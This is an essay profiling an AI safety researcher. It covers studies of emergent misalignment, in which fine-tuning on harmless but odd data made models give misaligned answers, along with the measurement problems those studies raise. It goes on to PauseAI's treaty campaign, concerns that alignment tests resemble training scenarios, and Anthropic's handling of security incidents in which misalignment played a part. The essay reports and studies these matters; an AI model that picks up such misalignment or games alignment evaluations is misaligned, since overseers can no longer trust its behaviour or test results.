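Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. After training on scatological data, 4.52% of its coherent answers were misaligned, against 5.88% after training on unpopular tastes. So the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1-nano or to Bostock's own runs, and the two datasets produce similar rates when the model is the same. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline, and say that a study claiming its harmful data taught a model something sinister should first show that the data has a larger effect than harmless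 but unusual data. I think this is a better use for the experiment than the one Bostock had in mind.

The same paper gives a reason not to rely on the exact figures. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is much wider than the gap between the rates for scatology and bad taste.

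Judges can also mistake off-topic answers for misaligned ones. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a write-up of a student project at Georgia Tech, describes a model trained on fiction that drifted into storytelling when a user asked a serious question about scuba diving. The usual judge marked this as misaligned, though the model had only carried over its training topic. When the students told the judge what the training data had been and instructed it to ignore such cases, the measured rates of misalignment fell. Jan Betley replied that this matters more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for establishing that it exists. Bostock's five worst answers would still count as misaligned fairly easily under the stricter test, but the comparison with the control depends on all the other answers.

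Answer length is a further problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length explained most of this effect. Bostock's control used the same questions, but an answer like "dog poo" is much shorter than what Claude normally writes, and the post doesn't mention matching the lengths.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt at an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, closer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and data. Before the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero. This work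 goes beyond earlier explanations. Soligo (2025) had listed their limits in a talk, including that nobody had tested them as predictions.

Li and colleagues also found that, in one model, bad medical advice and unpopular tastes shifted the internal state in very similar directions (a similarity of 0.80, where 1 is identical), which supports the idea that harmless data can have the same effect as harmful data. But when they rewrote the tastes as computer code and kept the content, the similarity to medical advice fell to −0.12. Across the datasets they tried, this change of format cut misalignment by about half. Bostock's data consisted of ordinary questions and answers, like the test questions, which may have helped it work on the first attempt. Li and colleagues also found that a model told to play an evil character doesn't show the same pattern with distance, which counts against the simplest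 version of the evil-chatbot story.

This doesn't explain why harmless answers about manure would push a model towards harm, but it suggests that the reason lies in details of the data that a title like "any crap" encourages people to ignore.

The joke clearly didn't help the field move on quickly. A year later, Li and colleagues were still complaining that most studies reported new cases found by chance instead of testing a general principle. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause emergent misalignment, in areas from legal advice to sports. It compares how the resulting models misbehave, with controls to separate the effect of the answers from that of the topic, which is much closer to the work Bostock wanted people to do.

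## Campaigning for a treaty while working on alignment, 2023 to 2026

Bostock campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, and also does research aimed at making such systems safer. According to Bostock's website, Bostock has volunteered regularly for PauseAI UK since 2023 and has argued for the treaty in public and directly to MPs. The website doesn't give these arguments, which may differ from PauseAI's own.

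### What PauseAI proposes

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. In its public statement, PauseAI asks governments to sign an international treaty that would stop developers from training the most powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to make it safe and can keep it under democratic control. In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the statement's description of the pause because some readers took it as a prediction that researchers would soon solve the safety problem.

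The proposal would ban only the training of the most powerful general systems. People could keep using the models they already have, and a specialised tool such as AlphaFold would probably fall outside the ban. In assessing laboratory AI in 2024, Bostock was likewise far more worried about general models than about specialised ones.

Such a treaty would most likely work by controlling computer chips. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Governments could cap the computing power used in a single training run, make chip sellers record their buyers, and send inspectors to large data centres. Tracking chips is much easier than tracking software, which anyone can copy. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so the cap would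 have to fall over time and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. A three-year pause would therefore be much easier to police than a thirty-year one.

### The British campaign

For PauseAI's first UK protest, in 2023, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. By February 2025, when world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI, the group was calling for an "AI Pause Treaty" and Miller wanted Britain to take the lead.

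A larger protest at DeepMind later in 2025 was about a narrower complaint. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and be open about how. PauseAI (2025) accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the testing report. Sixty UK politicians from more than ten parties signed PauseAI's open letter. That is a good result for a volunteer group, but asking a company to keep its promise commits a politician to much less than supporting a treaty does.

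PauseAI UK also trains campaigners. It ran PauseAI's first conference in June 2025 for around 60 volunteers, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the German group later organised a petition signed by 150 professors. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to PauseAI (2026), they wanted the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. Bostock's website doesn't list which of these events Bostock helped with.

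The marchers came for different reasons, including jobs, art, democracy and safety. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive Maxime Fournes tells them that they don't agree on everything but have all concluded that AI should slow down. That agreement may be enough for a march, but the coalition would be harder to hold together once governments asked what would let development resume, because proof that the next model is safe would not help an illustrator who has lost work to AI.

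PauseAI UK has imagined a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. A commenter under *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that if attendance doubled about every eight months from the 300 of early 2026, about 10,000 people would march in February 2029, the commenter's date for AI that outperforms top experts. That is a hundredth of the imagined million, and the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts the commenter was using, brought them forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Attendance needn't grow smoothly, though, and a frightening accident could bring out far more people in a week than years of leafleting. A movement would then need organisers and a clear demand ready. da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that such a movement could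 make governance efforts significantly more likely to succeed, and that people worried about AI have badly neglected it.

### "Nonviolence plus"

By the start of September 2026, PauseAI had publicly cut ties with PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, over Elmore's attacks on the character of people who work on AI. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagines the public turning on AI developers after a near-disaster. Developers might say they had broken no law, but Elmore points out that defendants at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders said the same.

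PauseAI said that attacking people's character was incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several users objected in the LessWrong thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one of them arguing that people need to judge each other's character to decide whom to work with. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he supported Nuremberg trials for AI company employees and saw nothing violent about asking a court to punish people who endanger everyone.

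Bostock didn't think Elmore was calling for violence either, but agreed with PauseAI about the language. Bostock found it "pretty threat-ish" to wish Nuremberg on somebody, because the Allies created new crimes there and hanged people for them. Bostock suggested an organisation could reasonably adopt "nonviolence plus", a rule against both violence and public statements that look like veiled calls for it or attract people already inclined to it.

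A recent attack gave reason for such caution. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In one, the suspect wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence.

Bostock's rule is a better reason for the split than the one PauseAI gave, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that harsh criticism is a form of violence. But it is hard to apply, because PauseAI tells people that a few companies may kill everyone they know, and some listeners could take that as a reason for violence however politely a campaigner puts it.

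Bostock later concluded that more than half of the disagreement with Habryka was about communication, after learning that Habryka was mostly against punishing people under retroactive laws. Bostock still wanted far fewer prosecutions than Habryka did, provided that the future was safe and the people involved could not endanger humanity again. According to another comment in the thread, restraint is also practical, because safety researchers inside AI companies could write papers for campaigners to show to politicians, but are unlikely to help a movement that promises to put them on trial.

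### Would a pause work?

Critics worry that a pause would never end. Biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them within a couple of years, under new safety rules. But the nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on weapons tests led to a 1963 treaty that still bans tests above ground. A permanent ban on advanced AI could deprive people of medicines and wealth. PauseAI replies that the pause should last as long as the problem does. This is a fair argument against a fixed end date, since a dangerous system doesn't become safe just because a date has passed. But the statement doesn't specify what would count as knowing how to build AI safely or who would decide, and the critics have a point unless both questions are answered.

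The other common objection is that rivals would carry on. The nuclear moratorium is a warning here too, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Some people therefore want the leading developer to pause only when it is about to build something dangerous, and to use its lead for safety work. If it were two years ahead, it could stop for almost two years and still be first. This needs no treaty, but the developer would have to know how far ahead it was and which system would be dangerous, and it would probably identify that system too late.

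PauseAI asks for a treaty that binds everyone, so that no one would have to stop alone. The difficulty is getting the United States and China to sign it and admit inspectors. They might do so if each believed that uncontrollable AI would threaten it regardless of who built it. Neither has shown much sign of acting on that belief, although PauseAI reported in its September 2025 newsletter that China's ambassador to Washington had called for cooperation to avoid "opening Pandora's box".

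The politics shifted in 2026. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a pause or slowdown as "pretty likely" after a string of incidents, above all an AI-driven hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its author supported a pause but had become warier after talking to a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. Some supporters may well have more doubts as a pause gets closer, because they have to think about who would run it.

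A pause might also hold back the research needed to end it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. That history is a strong argument against stopping all AI work, but a much weaker one against PauseAI's proposal, which would leave researchers with today's models. Researchers still have a great deal to learn from those models. For example, nobody has fully explained why harmless jokes about excrement made a small model more harmful in Bostock's 2025 experiment.

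### Research at Arcadia Impact

Bostock works on the Alignment Team at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, alongside members of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Bostock studies how a language model's motivations and behaviour change when researchers train it to behave in one specific way. Developers often train models this way, for instance to finish more coding tasks, and they need to know what else the training has changed. Bostock has also done research on monitoring AI systems that might be misaligned, and spoke about it at a conference in Berkeley in 2026.

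In a 2026 comment, Bostock suspects companies of testing their models' alignment badly. Some train a model on automatically generated scenarios and then test it on others. When this became common about a year earlier, Bostock thought it looked like training on the test, but was told that the two sets of scenarios differed in important ways. Bostock now thinks that suspicion was correct, because the training and test scenarios resemble each other more than either resembles ordinary use. If so, a good score shows that the model behaves well in artificial scenarios, but is much weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

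Bostock is more pessimistic still about systems far more capable than people. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, posted around 1 March 2026, Bostock accepts for the sake of argument the theory that a language model learns to play many characters and that later training selects one of them, such as Anthropic's Claude. But the model's training data contains nothing written by a real superintelligent AI, so if further training made the model superintelligent, it would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude behaves. People's values would also change if they had longer to think, and Bostock sees no reason why the model's extrapolation should match the values they would reach.

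This doesn't show that the guess would be bad. Developers might also make models more capable in small steps and correct the model's character at each step. That would work only while they could still recognise mistakes, which gets harder as the model surpasses them in ability. If Bostock is right, an assistant's good behaviour today is poor evidence that its much more capable successors will behave well, and an alignment researcher who believes that has a reason to want a treaty as well.

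How urgent a treaty is depends on how soon such systems arrive, and Bostock doesn't seem to have published a forecast. The closest thing to one is a joke in the thought experiment about jailing an oil executive, where Bostock had every AI chip magically melt in 2027 so that the world of 2055 would be free of AI. Presumably Bostock expects AI to have changed a great deal by 2055 if the chips survive, but most people on LessWrong would say the same.

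### AI companies and the November 2026 plan

In 2024 Bostock joked about trusting AI companies to act responsibly. By September 2026 criticism of the companies was much more specific. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had led dozens of colleagues in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both replied, but neither gave enough information to satisfy him, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In its own assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests, in which Claude's instructions wrongly described it as offline. A search of the company's records found no other cases as serious.

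Bostock objected that Anthropic had told Casar the incidents were not due to misalignment, when its own report said misalignment was part of the problem. Bostock saw the same habit in Anthropic's response to SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to publish and follow a risk policy but specifies little about its contents. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with what Bostock considers a weaker one. Bostock suggested that Anthropic might behave this way because it thinks so highly of itself that it sees little value in outside scrutiny, or because it hired ordinary communications staff who play down risks by default.

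At first Bostock called Anthropic's message to Casar "strained" but within the bounds of the facts. In a later note, Bostock calls it "pretty deceptive" and explains it differently, by comparing AI companies to language models with two characters. On this account, senior people are thoughtful in long essays and say that the world may need to slow down, but the company tries to keep its power and avoid oversight when it deals with governments. Bostock credits individuals, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who said publicly that the message to Casar was a mistake. In another comment, Bostock says that many people in AI face an unusual problem, because doing the right thing there takes great skill as well as effort.

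Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a thoughtful essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). In it, he proposes laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

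A country could pass such laws without waiting for its rivals, so they would be far easier to start than a treaty. But the required delay would end after two or three months even if nobody knew how to make the model safe, whereas PauseAI would keep development stopped until somebody did. A pause campaigner could still support Amodei's laws as a first step, because evaluators already working inside the companies would help anyone enforcing a treaty later.

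Bostock's comments about the two characters predate the plan, but they suggest that Anthropic deserves little credit for an essay. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is harder to dismiss because Anthropic loses time against its competitors. On Bostock's account, Anthropic's requests when lawmakers start drafting the bill would be better evidence than the essay or the delay.
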